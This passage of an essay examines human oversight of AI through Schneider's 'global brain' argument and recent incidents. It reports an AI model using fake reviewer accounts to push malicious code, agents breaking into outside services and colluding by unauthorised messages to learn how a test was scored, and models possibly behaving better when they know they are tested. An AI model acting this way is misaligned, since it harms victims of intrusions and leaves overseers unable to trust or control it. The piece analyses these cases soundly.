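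Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested. If they behaved better because they knew, the results are weak evidence of how they would behave outside a test.

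Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare overall, but it is much weaker evidence about how often they happen when a model has both a hard goal and a way to cheat, since most transcripts offer no such opportunity.

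Rare failures also matter more for software than for people, because one company may run thousands of copies at once. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one run out of 1,000. If a company runs 1,200 copies and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one harmful run is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. The risk could be greater if the copies encourage each other.

### Schneider's argument, premise by premise

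If the values a model learns from humanity are unreliable, people need to be able to intervene. The global brain view seems to guarantee that they can, since it counts people as part of the brain. Schneider gives the most careful recent argument that people are part of it.

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent". This covers superintelligence, which would beat people at everything, and also what she calls savant systems, which are far better than people in some ways and strangely bad in others.
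2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain. It has a worldwide presence on the internet, includes or works with the leading apps and search engines, and adapts as a whole, as an economy does.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" in it, which means that they both send it information and receive feedback. A humidity sensor only sends information, so it is a node of a simpler kind.
4. If all this holds, those people are part of a global brain.

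She thinks the first premise is already true because chatbots are savants. She thinks the third is also true, since an ordinary phone with a social media account satisfies it, as a brain implant would. She leaves the second open because companies and governments may have systems whose abilities and connections outsiders can't see, but she expects it to become true within five to ten years.

The argument seems valid, but its conclusion does little for safety. When someone lingers over an upsetting video, the platform shows her more of them. She is a dynamical node by Schneider's definition, and she has influenced the system, but she hasn't corrected it and may not know that she influenced it. To act as a check on a system, people must be able to see what it is doing, judge whether that is acceptable, and stop it, but they can be nodes without any of these abilities.

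People can even lose some of their power by joining a larger whole. Schneider uses the term "dissolvence" for the freedom that parts lose when they combine. A cell in an animal, for example, can no longer live as it might alone. The early writers liked the comparison with a body but paid less attention to how little influence a cell has.

Schneider distinguishes two forms of global brain. A "leashed" one is under an organisation's control, while an "autonomous" one sets goals and acts on them, possibly in ways its owners can't predict or understand. She allows for mixtures, such as a system that a company controls most of the time but that has some parts acting on their own.

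How safe human control makes an AI depends on who has that control. The same worldwide network of sensors could be used to warn of epidemics or to track a government's critics. Goertzel and Pitt, who wanted to link AI closely to the global brain, distrusted any elite that claims to know what is best for everyone. They leaned towards developing AI in the open, where many people can look for flaws, though they accepted that terrorists could copy the work.

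### Systems that nobody owns as a whole

Developers usually think about controlling one system at a time. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife in early 2023, Microsoft could change the chatbot. Schneider's "megasystem control problem" arises when the trouble comes from interactions among many companies' systems. No company or government has authority over all of those systems. Schneider compares studying each product separately to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves.

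A case from 2011 shows how harmless parts can combine badly. Two Amazon booksellers used programs to price the same book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because that seller planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a round, until one copy cost more than $23 million.

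People noticed and fixed it. Amazon could also have capped prices, because it ran the marketplace where the programs operated. Schneider's problem is harder because there may be no such place. She adds that even experts may not be able to tell where one network ends and another begins, since a single app can feed data to several. People can't supervise a system if they don't know what belongs to it.

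She had limited evidence. In one example, teams of OpenAI's agents playing a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage over their opponents.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. TechSpot reports that they also compromised accounts on four other online services. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that many of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

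The agents solved problems collectively through a shared message board, much as Wikipedia's editors coordinate through a page, but no people took part. Every agent had learned from human writing, but that did not prevent the attack. Heylighen's case for the network is mostly about how well groups solve problems. The attack is evidence that agents can have that ability without the restraint he hoped would come with it.

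It was also an easier problem than Schneider's, because one company ran all the agents and could, at least in principle, read every message and switch every agent off. If OpenAI didn't notice in time that its own agents were talking to each other, several rival companies would probably find it harder to notice when their agents do.

### The person who said no

The involvement argument did get some support that July. The maintainer who read and rejected Mythos 5's code worked for neither AISI nor Anthropic, and the project's ordinary practice of having a person review changes stopped the attack. Goertzel and Pitt quote a programmers' saying for this principle: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

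The attack shows how fragile this protection is, because Mythos 5 was faking the reviewers. People have done this too. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many servers, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow. Jia Tan took control and added a backdoor. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. Journalists and security researchers wrote about the case at length, so descriptions of the method are very likely in recent models' training data.

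People can also review only a small part of what agents do, as Anthropic's internal figures show. A maintainer can read ten proposed changes a week, but if agents send her a thousand, she will have to let software sort them, and her involvement will depend on how well it does so.

Heylighen's fourth claim, that values cannot simply be written into a machine or grow inside it, did not account for a machine learning values from the human record. Claude learned enough from that record to write good ethical advice. But the record also contains blackmail, fake accounts and stories about murderous computers, and training doesn't reliably determine which parts of it a model will draw on when it acts.

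Anthropic's results with documents about its constitution are further evidence against Heylighen's claim, since the company wrote values down and the model's behaviour changed. His reason for the claim, that people weigh their values differently from one situation to the next, is better supported. Examples that worked through the reasons for an action changed the model's behaviour far more than examples that showed only the right action.

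Anthropic now uses inherited values to protect human involvement. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) asks current models not to undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI during this phase of its development. This is sensible, but if training fails to give a model good values, it may also fail to make the model accept correction. The maintainer's refusal did not depend on Mythos 5's values, so it still worked when those values failed.
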